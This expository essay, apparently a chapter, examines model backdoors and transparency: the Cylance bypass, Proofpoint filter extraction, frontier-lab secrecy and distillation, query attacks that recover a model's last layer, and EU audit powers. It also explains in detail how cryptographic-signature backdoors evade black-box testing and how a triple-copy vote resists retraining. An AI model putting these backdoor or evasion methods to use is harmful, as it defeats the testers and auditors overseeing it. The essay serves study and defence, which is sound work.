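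In use, though, the weakness was hard to distinguish from a backdoor. One trigger made the product classify most malicious files as harmless, and the product behaved normally without it. Ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal the weakness, because the trigger text normally appeared in the game, where "harmless" was the correct answer. Cylance's test on malware from later years measured something else. TrojAI's researchers would call the bias towards the game a natural trojan.

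A dishonest employee could have produced the same model by making an exception for a game, retraining, and claiming that the exception was meant to prevent false alarms. The employee might have preferred a trigger that rivals could not guess, but a popular game would have been a better excuse. The weights alone could not show whether the exception was malicious, but company records might, for example if they contained customers' complaints about the game from before someone added the exception.

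### Does secrecy protect a classifier?

The best argument for secrecy is that far more people can use a weakness than can find it. Loan applicants who learn a scoring rule may game it, but malware authors can also share or sell what they learn. CERT/CC warned that unsophisticated attackers could exploit the Cylance flaw, since they only had to add text to a file. Finding the flaw had taken two specialists in reverse engineering. Attackers would not have needed that expertise if Cylance had published its model with a list of the text it treated as a sign that a file was safe. Secrecy that delays an attack also gives the vendor time to find and repair the flaw first.

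There is experimental support for this argument. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied attackers who cannot examine or query the model they want to fool. Such attackers alter an image until it fools a substitute model of their own, then hope that it also fools the target. The study covered nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, some of which their developers had defended against altered images. Attackers did better when their substitute matched the target, with both defended or both undefended:

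- Against undefended targets, undefended substitutes reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best defended substitute on one set of images, and by 25 points more on another.
- Against defended targets, even the least effective defended substitute had an advantage over undefended ones, but only of 4.6 and 1.7 points.

So a vendor can gain some security by not revealing whether its model is defended, but these averages suggest that the gain is large for models with no defence and small for the others. This kind of secrecy therefore mainly helps vendors who have left their models undefended, and their customers have the strongest reason to want to know that. The experiment also assumes that attackers have no access to the target before they attack, whereas Cylance's customers had the model on their own computers and could test as many files as they liked.

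The classic reply to arguments for secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key, an idea now called Kerckhoffs's principle. This is practical because a key is short and easy to replace, whereas an army that relies on a secret design has to replace the design once it leaks. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe a broad consensus in computer security that hiding how a system works is not an adequate defence, though they accept that experts may never agree on which kind of transparency suits every system.

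Cylance's classifier had nothing equivalent to such a key. The key that decrypted the model file does not count, because every customer received it with the product. The secret was which features the model treated as evidence that a file was safe, and these were the same in every copy. When this leaked, the company had to send all its customers a changed model. Ashkenazy doubted that retraining would be simple, because a model without the bias towards games might start flagging them as malware again.

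The Cylance case does not show that antivirus companies should publish their models. A good cipher can be public because it stays secure when attackers know how it works, but nobody has built a malware classifier that does. CERT/CC expected no easy fix because it regarded the flaw as one case of a common weakness in machine learning. Kerckhoffs's principle is more useful here as a way to test a product. The vendor assumes that attackers already have the model and asks what would still stop them. In July 2019, very little would have stopped attackers who had CylancePROTECT's model. CERT/CC advised developers to keep using signatures and other traditional methods alongside machine learning, and customers to scan downloads at another point, such as the mail server. These additional checks help whether or not the model is secret, as long as the model's result cannot override them.

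Disclosure also had drawbacks. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called it completely irresponsible to publish without first telling Cylance, as the researchers had done. The researchers initially withheld the name of the game and the text, but released both in a September update that described the home edition as still vulnerable. Customers might have been safer if Cylance had invited outsiders to inspect the model under an agreement to report problems privately. An inspector with the exception list would have had the same clue as the researchers without reverse-engineering anything.

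### Copying Proofpoint's email filter

A vendor can avoid Cylance's main difficulty by keeping the model on machines that attackers do not control, but this may not be enough if attackers can see the model's scores. Proofpoint, which sells email security to companies, had a spam filter that wrote its scores into message headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, collected emails with their scores and trained a copycat model on them. Reconstructing a closed model from its outputs in this way is called model extraction, and researchers have also tried it on language models.

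With the copy, an attacker can study which words improve a score without sending anything to the real filter. Pearce and Landers did not need Proofpoint's weights or code to do this. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that attackers could use what they learn to write malicious emails that receive favourable scores.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. According to the company, the copied score was an intermediate result that did not directly decide what to block, and the engine that produced it handled only spam, not viruses. Outsiders could get scores from bounce messages (automatic replies to emails sent to invalid addresses), but correctly configured systems would not send these. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also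 used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient.

If that description is accurate, the newer engine comes closer to what Kerckhoffs recommended than Cylance's did, because the part an attacker needs to know keeps changing and a stolen copy soon goes out of date. Frequent updates alone offer less protection, since a copy may have learned broad patterns that stay the same between updates. Proofpoint also told customers that they could remove the scores from the headers without weakening the filter. But customers had mainly used those scores to see how the filter rated their mail, so removing them would leave customers knowing less about a model they could not inspect.

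## What frontier laboratories withhold and what regulators can demand

Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable language models, keep most of these models on their own servers. Customers send text through an API (an interface that lets one program use another) and receive text back. Proofpoint protected its spam filter in much the same way, but a frontier model costs far more to develop, so its owner has more to lose if someone copies it. The laboratories also withhold facts that would less obviously help someone copy a model, such as where they got their training data.

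### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The index, now in its third edition, has 100 indicators, each describing something a company could disclose. Thirty-four cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, and the others cover the model itself and what happens after its release. The team contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports about their flagship models. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves, with some help from an AI agent.

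| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. These averages are hard to compare because the method changed. In 2024 companies could for the first time submit information they had never published, which raised their scores. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter, which probably lowered scores. Some changes at individual companies are clearer. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though it finished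 in the top group.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) no points for information about the model itself. The basic indicator in this category covers the model's size, architecture, components, and input and output types. Anyone can see whether a chatbot accepts pictures, so the missing items are presumably the size and architecture. Companies were also secretive about training data, and Stanford HAI reports that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about theirs. None of the 13 companies assessed adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so buyers cannot tell how much of a good score comes from the model having seen the questions during training.

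The published group averages imply that the five open-weight companies scored about 50 on average and the eight closed ones about 35. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The three more influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, which is below the typical closed company's score.

The index measures disclosure, so a company could score 100 and still sell a model with a backdoor. Developers have also since replaced some of the models it scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. For someone worried about backdoors, the index is mainly useful for showing which records an investigator would have to request. An investigator who suspected poisoned data, for example, would need a list of data sources, which most companies do not publish in any detail.

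IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand this information before they buy. Their models are also not among the most capable, so rivals have less to gain from studying them.

### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. When OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed customers a summary instead of the trace. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the traces. OpenAI hoped to read them for signs that a model was, for example, trying to manipulate a user. It thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make its traces presentable, and it did not want to show customers traces from a model without that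 training.

The monitoring argument is a reason for OpenAI to leave the reasoning traces unaltered, but not a reason to keep them from an outside auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. A trace might mention the input feature that triggered a strange answer, and a summary might omit it. Reading traces would not be a reliable test, because a trace need not include everything that influences the model's answer, but customers who see only summaries cannot try it.

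Competition has since become a more prominent reason for withholding information. Anthropic (2026) explains in its September threat report that Claude summarises its reasoning so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training another model. With its Fable 5.1 model, the company also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions or messages that come before a piece of reasoning. It warns that customers may have to adjust software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation. The restriction also affects honest testers, who might want to change one early message and keep everything after it the same.

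Vendors' protections for hidden reasoning have not always worked. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), researchers recovered it from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found 182 passwords or other credentials in reasoning that developers had unknowingly published in their logs.

### Products that run on another company's model

A customer may not know which company's model is answering. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of forwarding selected requests from people using DeepSeek's models through coding tools such as Claude Code.

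Anthropic competes with both companies, and its evidence comes from its own logs and judgement about who controlled the accounts. But it would be embarrassed if some of the details were found to be invented. The relayed requests included working passwords for a Russian government database and internal code from several Chinese companies, which the senders presumably did not want an American company to have.

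If the accusation is true, it undermines a common way of checking a model. Moonshot publishes weights for Kimi models, so a cautious customer could download them, test them and then rent the same model from Moonshot for convenience. The tests would not cover answers that came from Claude. The customer would also be trusting a second vendor they hadn't chosen. Nobody has suggested that Claude inserted anything malicious into these answers, but a company could redirect requests to a worse model in the same way.

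### Competition and distillation

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training data and training method from its 2023 technical report on the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes the two reasons OpenAI gave, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". At the time, outsiders had to take the first reason largely on trust, but several companies have since published figures about attempts to copy their models.

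These attempts use distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes it as a cheap way to transfer abilities from a large model to a small one with little loss. Companies routinely distil their own models. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model without permission, which most leading vendors forbid.

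In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee earlier that month, according to Liu's CNN report *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). Anthropic's September report gave much larger figures. They cover periods of different lengths, so the last column of the table gives each as a daily average.

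| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges claimed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

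Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate is more than three times Moonshot's. The rates are not fully comparable either, because the shorter periods may be the busiest ones. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba also rose quickly. In a June letter to two US senators, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic counted 28 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 620,000 a day. Either the traffic grew sharply after that, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

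The US government supports the accusations. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

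Anthropic has an interest in how governments respond. Liu reports that Anthropic argued that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for US export controls, which it already supported. That interest does not make its figures wrong, but a more serious limitation is that they count exchanges and do not measure how much the accused companies' models improved. Some of the traffic had other purposes, since Moonshot allegedly used Claude to serve customers and Zhipu used it to clean up data it had already collected.

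Even if the distillation figures are all correct, they justify only some of the secrecy. Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so hiding the architecture or training data does not prevent it. Hiding reasoning traces does make it harder, because a student model learns more from worked steps than from answers alone. Checking who opens an account also helps. The accusations are therefore a good argument for hiding reasoning traces, as OpenAI began doing in 2024, but a poor one for most of what it withheld in 2023. Rivals could plausibly read about an expensive discovery and use it for free, which is a competitive argument for hiding architecture and training methods, but the distillation figures are not evidence for it.

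In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that, according to Anthropic, the safeguards mistakenly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, and that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic can only measure the reduction in distillation it detects. Even a 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the total that Anthropic attributed to three companies in February.

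### Copying weights through queries

Distillation produces a model that behaves similarly to the original but has different weights. Carlini and colleagues showed that queries can also reveal the original's weights, for one layer.

A language model first turns the text it has received into a list of h numbers. Its last layer, a table of weights W, then turns these into a score for each of the l tokens that could come next:

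scores = W · g(p),

where p is the text and g(p) is the list of h numbers. There are far more possible tokens than numbers in the list. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096.

This difference gives h away. Suppose that h is 2 and l is 5. Each answer is then a list of five scores, but the model calculated all five from only two numbers. After two sufficiently different answers, every later answer is a mixture of the first two (for example, three times the first minus the second). Someone who collects answers and sees that the third adds nothing new can conclude that h is 2. In general, if Q is the table of collected answers,

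h ≥ rank(Q),

where the rank is the number of answers that are not mixtures of the others. With enough varied queries, the two sides are almost always equal. Real models round their numbers, so no answer is an exact mixture, but the researchers could still see a sharp drop in how much each further answer added. For an open model with h = 2,048, they found the drop at 2,047.

The collected answers also reveal W, but with its columns mixed together. The researchers obtain W · G, where G is an h × h matrix that they cannot determine. They proved that, for a typical language model, no method of this kind can recover W exactly.

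Commercial APIs did not show the score of every token, but some showed the most likely tokens with their probabilities and let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. This was enough to reconstruct the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and learned that their hidden dimensions (h) were 1,024 and 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they found only the hidden dimension, which cost under $200, and estimated that extracting the whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

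Anyone with $200 could learn one fact about a model's size that companies had treated as a secret. But the attack left nearly all of the weights hidden. In the largest LLaMA model the team tested, the last layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. A customer could not use this method to obtain a model and search it for a backdoor.

Vendors fear that others will copy their models, which gives them a reason to limit what their APIs return. This makes auditing harder, because auditors can use the probabilities behind each answer to guide their search for bad behaviour. A vendor could avoid this problem by giving approved auditors a more detailed interface than it gives ordinary customers.

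### Misuse and stolen weights

OpenAI's second reason in 2023 was safety. Vendors train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological weapons, and they monitor how customers use them. Someone who has the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without monitoring. A vendor also cannot recall weights once others have copied them. This is a strong reason to withhold the weights of a model that could do serious damage, even if the vendor has no competitors.

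The evidence that safeguards matter comes largely from vendors. Anthropic reports that models distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it gives no figures. It also says that Zhipu's staff gave up trying to harvest hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. If this account is accurate, safeguards on a closed model do influence what determined users try to do with it, although in this case the users continued their efforts on other models.

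Companies' safety policies treat the theft of weights as a separate danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published frameworks that call for tighter security as models become more dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic described one security measure that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding its weights. Because the weights are so large, this gives the company time to notice a theft. A one-terabyte file would take about 28 hours to copy at ten megabytes a second.

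An attacker who can change a model's weights, rather than only copy them, could plant a backdoor, so good security also protects customers. But customers cannot check this security, and it does not protect them from vendor staff who are authorized to alter the model. The risk of theft also does not rule out de facto white-box access for inspectors. It is even less relevant to training data, because a list of the websites and books a company used would not help a thief obtain the model.

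### Lawsuits over training data

The risk of being sued gives companies an obvious reason to hide their training data, though they rarely say so. In September 2025, Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) reports a settlement of $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

The size of the settlement makes sense under US copyright law, which lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 per registered work for deliberate infringement, or between $375 million and $75 billion for 500,000 works. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was lawful, but did not extend this to keeping pirated copies. Anthropic's liability therefore depended on where it had obtained the books, which is the kind of information that the transparency index covers and most companies withhold.

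Secrecy may delay or prevent some lawsuits from authors, who need some evidence that a company used their work before they can sue. It is less useful once a suit is under way, because a court can order the company to hand over its records, so a company cannot rely on it to defeat a strong claim. Secrecy also does not prove that a particular company fears lawsuits. A company with legal data might hide its sources because the list is valuable to competitors. Outsiders cannot tell these motives apart, just as they could not tell whether Northpointe had anything to hide.

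### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act gives regulators access to much of what companies do not publish. It applies to anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, the supplier must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, on request. The documentation must cover:

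- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the design choices and the training process
- the type and origin of the data, and how the company selected it
- the computing power used for training, and the known or estimated energy use

Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter set of documents, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Under the Commission's template, this summary lists the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Suppliers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of technical documents unless the model poses "systemic risk" under the Act, which is presumed for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

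These documents would not reveal a backdoor planted by the supplier, because the supplier writes them. They could still help find one that somebody else had planted. If researchers found that a dataset had been poisoned, the AI Office could ask which models had used it. The public summary might be enough to answer that for a large dataset, but an attacker can poison a small website that the summary never mentions.

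Article 92 of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the documents it has received are not enough to judge whether the supplier is obeying the law, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase seems broad enough to include weights, but the article does not mention them, and a supplier might dispute this reading. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and a company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

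Vendors cannot cite trade secrecy as a general reason to refuse regulators' requests. Article 78 protects their trade secrets and source code by requiring authorities to keep them confidential, request only the data they strictly need, store it securely and delete it when they have finished. This resembles the procedure for individual explanations in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

So the Commission could legally search a frontier model for a backdoor, and only this measure, of those discussed here, clearly lets a public authority do so against the supplier's wishes. But the Commission needs grounds to begin, and a well-hidden backdoor would not provide them. Even with the weights, experts would have the same problem as the TrojAI teams, who had no reliable way to find triggers in large language models. And if a company secretly forwards requests to someone else's model, examining the company's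 own model will not reveal this. The experts would need to see the code that decides where each request goes.

### Audits, the accord and embedded evaluators

American measures rely more on private auditors. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. A register can help companies and the public find auditors, but registration does not entitle an auditor to see any model's weights or training records.

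An audit requirement could be more useful, depending on what the auditor has to examine. Many safety laws and policies call for a company to write and follow a plan. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its plan could approve one that ran every test in the plan and still had a backdoor in its model. To look for a backdoor, the auditor would need access to the weights and training records, permission to run experiments the company did not design, and enough time to run them.

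The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, provides for outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could invite its auditor to search for backdoors under the accord, but an auditor who was refused the weights would have no legal remedy.

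Evaluators embedded in AI companies might see more than an auditor who arrives when a model is finished and has to look for a backdoor among billions of weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator present during training could check where data came from, who changed the training code, and whether the model that customers use is the one the company tested. The evaluator would need access to the relevant records and the freedom to report what they contain.

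Such voluntary arrangements are most promising when the company is a victim, for example of a dishonest employee or a poisoned dataset. It then wants the evaluator to find the backdoor and has good reason to open its records. A company that planted the backdoor itself could withhold incriminating records, since it would decide which ones the evaluator saw.

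## A loan model with a backdoor that queries cannot reveal

A customer who cannot see a model's weights or the vendor's records can still test the model by sending it inputs. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest vendor can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of such testing will reveal. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that decides loan applications.

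In this hypothetical example, the model receives an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank checks its accuracy on applications that it withheld from the supplier. But the supplier can get any application approved with a tiny change, and sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants which details to alter. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) describes a similar hypothetical fraud against a tax authority, in which tax evaders pay to learn how to write their address so that the model accepts their return.

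### What "undetectable" means

The definition starts with an honest training procedure, Train, which takes examples and returns a classifier h. The classifier answers 1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). A backdoor consists of two other procedures:

- Backdoor takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a slightly different input x′ for which the classifier gives the opposite answer.

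In symbols,

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ,

where γ is the largest change the supplier allows itself.

Now imagine a tester who can query a model but not look inside it, and who finally answers "honest" or "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable under black-box access if, for every efficient tester,

|Pr[tester answers "backdoored" when querying h] − Pr[tester answers "backdoored" when querying h̃]| is negligible.

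"Efficient" and "negligible" both refer to a security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the key. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A negligible quantity eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power, as 2⁻ⁿ does. The supplier can therefore make the backdoor harder to detect by choosing a longer key, with little extra work. A tester who receives one of the two models at random and has to identify it will be right barely more than half the time.

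The definition compares the backdoored model with an honestly trained one, so it does not require either to be good. If honest training would produce a model biased against some applicants, the backdoored model has the same bias.

### A secret pattern

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that uses no cryptography. The supplier divides the numbers in the input into n groups. The backdoor checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values and compares the results with a secret list of n entries, each marked odd or even. If they all match, the sign of one chosen number decides the output.

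A randomly chosen list matches a given input with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 2,048, a size the paper suggests, that is about 1 in 10⁶¹⁶, so a tester has no realistic chance of matching the list by chance. The supplier, who knows the list, needs to change at most one number in each group, plus the number that decides the output.

But once the supplier starts selling altered inputs, anyone who collects enough of them can work out the secret from what they have in common, and then alter new ones without paying. The supplier can prevent this with digital signatures.

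### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets people check who approved a message without letting them forge that person's approval. The signer generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. The signer uses the signing key to compute a number from the message, called the signature. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a signature fits a message.

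A toy version of the RSA signature scheme shows how checking can be easier than signing. The signer chooses the primes 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55, along with the exponent 3. Knowing the two primes lets the signer calculate a secret exponent, 27. To sign the message 2, the signer raises 2 to the power 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 18. Anyone can check this signature by calculating 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55.

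A forger who factors 55 into 5 and 11 can also find the secret exponent. Real keys therefore use numbers with hundreds of digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time on existing computers. Real schemes also scramble the message before signing it. Without this step, a forger could pick any number as the signature and calculate which message it fits.

The backdoor needs a signature scheme in which even someone who has obtained signatures on many messages of their choice cannot sign a new message or find a second signature for an old one. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them, so if they don't, a bank's other security would be at risk too.

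### One application

The supplier treats each input as having three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the decision it wants, and a space σ for a signature. The backdoored model works as follows:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

Here y = 0 means "approve" and y = 1 means "refuse". The model contains the verification key, and the supplier keeps the signing key, which is the backdoor key.

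The input must be long enough to hold the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest hiding the change in the least significant bits of the requested amount, but an amount below $1 million, written in cents, has only about 27 bits. Signatures are commonly hundreds of bits long, and the proof assumes that the input is longer than the signature. A form with five short fields is probably too small for this backdoor, but a file with detailed financial records is large enough.

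Suppose the bank also asks for a list of 600 recent expenses. The supplier uses a 512-bit signature and reads one bit from each of 513 expenses, counting an even number of cents as 0 and an odd number as 1. One of these bits is y, and the other 512 are the signature. Everything else in the file, including the dollar amounts, is w.

Ana earns $24,000 a year and asks to borrow $20,000, which the honest model would refuse. She pays the supplier, which sets y to 0, signs the file and sends it back with about half of the 513 expenses changed by one cent. Even if all 513 changed, the changes would add up to only $5.13.

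| Version of Ana's file | Valid signature? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Refused |
| After the supplier's changes | Yes | Approved |
| Changed file, with one more expense altered by a cent | No | Refused |
| Changed file, with the loan raised to $25,000 | No | Refused |

The signature covers the whole file, so Ana has to go back to the supplier if she wants a larger loan. The supplier can charge for every application.

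Images have much more room for a signature. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built this kind of backdoor for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). They hide a message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of chosen pixels, where the change is too small to see. A separate program extracts the message and signature, checks them, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 lowest-order bits, and a signature takes up only a small fraction of them.

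### Why testing fails

The honest and backdoored models disagree only on applications that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an application would have forged a signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, then so is finding such an application, even for a tester who has read the model and knows the verification key.

A search guided by small changes in the model's score does not help either. For a file without a valid signature, the backdoored model returns exactly the honest model's score, even if the signature is wrong by a single bit, so the tester cannot tell when a guess is close.

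The same reasoning explains why the bank's accuracy check does not detect the backdoor. If a noticeable fraction of ordinary applications contained valid signatures by chance, a forger could obtain signatures by reading them. The backdoored model will therefore almost certainly give the same answer as the honest model on every application in the bank's test set, however large the set is. By contrast, the backdoored road-sign networks in BadNets lost some accuracy on ordinary signs.

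### Why customers cannot copy the trick

Ana could show her altered file to a friend, but the signature would not fit the friend's application. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. They define it by comparing two attackers who both have the model, one of whom can also ask the supplier to activate the backdoor on any inputs. Each tries to produce two similar inputs that receive different answers, and the attacker with the supplier's help may not reuse an altered input from the supplier. The backdoor is non-replicable if the supplier's help only negligibly improves the chance of success.

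The definition has to be comparative because the honest model may have its own adversarial examples, which anyone might find. The proof shows that an attacker without the supplier's help can simulate one who has it. The unaided attacker generates a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key into a copy of the model, and can then sign any file the other attacker would have sent to the supplier. Any new weak spot found this way must also exist in the original model, because finding one that depended on a signature would require forging that signature.

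Non-replicability protects the supplier's business and also limits the damage. Anyone who learned about BadNets' yellow square or the game text that fooled Cylance could use it. But a thousand of the supplier's customers could publish their files without helping anyone else get a loan through the backdoor, unless the signing key leaked too.

### What someone who reads the model might notice

The proof covers a bank that can only send queries. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor, because their construction makes no attempt to hide the signature check. They show that some signature schemes need only a network four layers deep, which might look fairly natural inside a larger one, but they do not prove that an inspector would miss it. (The same paper also has backdoors that stay hidden from people with the weights,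 though only in networks with a single hidden layer, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out.)

This backdoor therefore gives a dishonest vendor a reason to keep its model closed. If the vendor also hosts the model, it can put the signature check in a separate filter instead of the network.

If an inspector found the check, the supplier could claim that it served an honest purpose. Ngo and colleagues use the same mechanism to watermark a model, so that a company can prove a stolen copy is its own, and to identify which authorised user leaked a model. The inspector would know that signed inputs receive special treatment, but not whether the supplier had ever signed a loan application. A bank should refuse a model whose supplier can override its decisions, whatever the stated purpose.

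The supplier could not install such a check just by mislabelling training examples, as in BadNets. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if a model can learn a trigger rule from the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too, by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, attacker and defender both succeeded with an easy secret and both did no better than chance with a hard one. Kaneko assumes that the defender can read the weights and has a representative sample of triggering inputs, which may be difficult to get. Under these assumptions, the bank can rule out an outsider who only slipped poisoned examples into the training data as the source of the signature check, but not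 someone who could edit the weights or the code.

### Further training

If the bank has the weights, it might train the model further on its own data to try to disrupt a backdoor it cannot find. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's errors. But none of the bank's examples contains a valid signature, so the check rejects them all. In most natural designs, a small change to the check's weights then makes no difference to the output, so training leaves the check unchanged while updating the rest of the model.

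Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more general result, that a supplier can make any network resist this kind of training. The supplier puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. If each copy outputs 0 or 1, the final unit outputs 1 when

copy 1 + copy 2 + copy 3 ≥ 1.5.

Changing one weight can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final unit's weights do not affect the vote either. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, whatever training data and error measure the bank uses, so the training leaves the model unchanged.

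This is not a very practical way to deceive a bank. A model that does not change during further training would look suspicious, and anyone who examined it would find three identical networks. The vote also relies on each copy outputting 0 or 1, whereas many models output graded scores. The plain signature check is a more serious threat because the bank would see its model improve with further training, as expected.

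### Adding noise to the inputs

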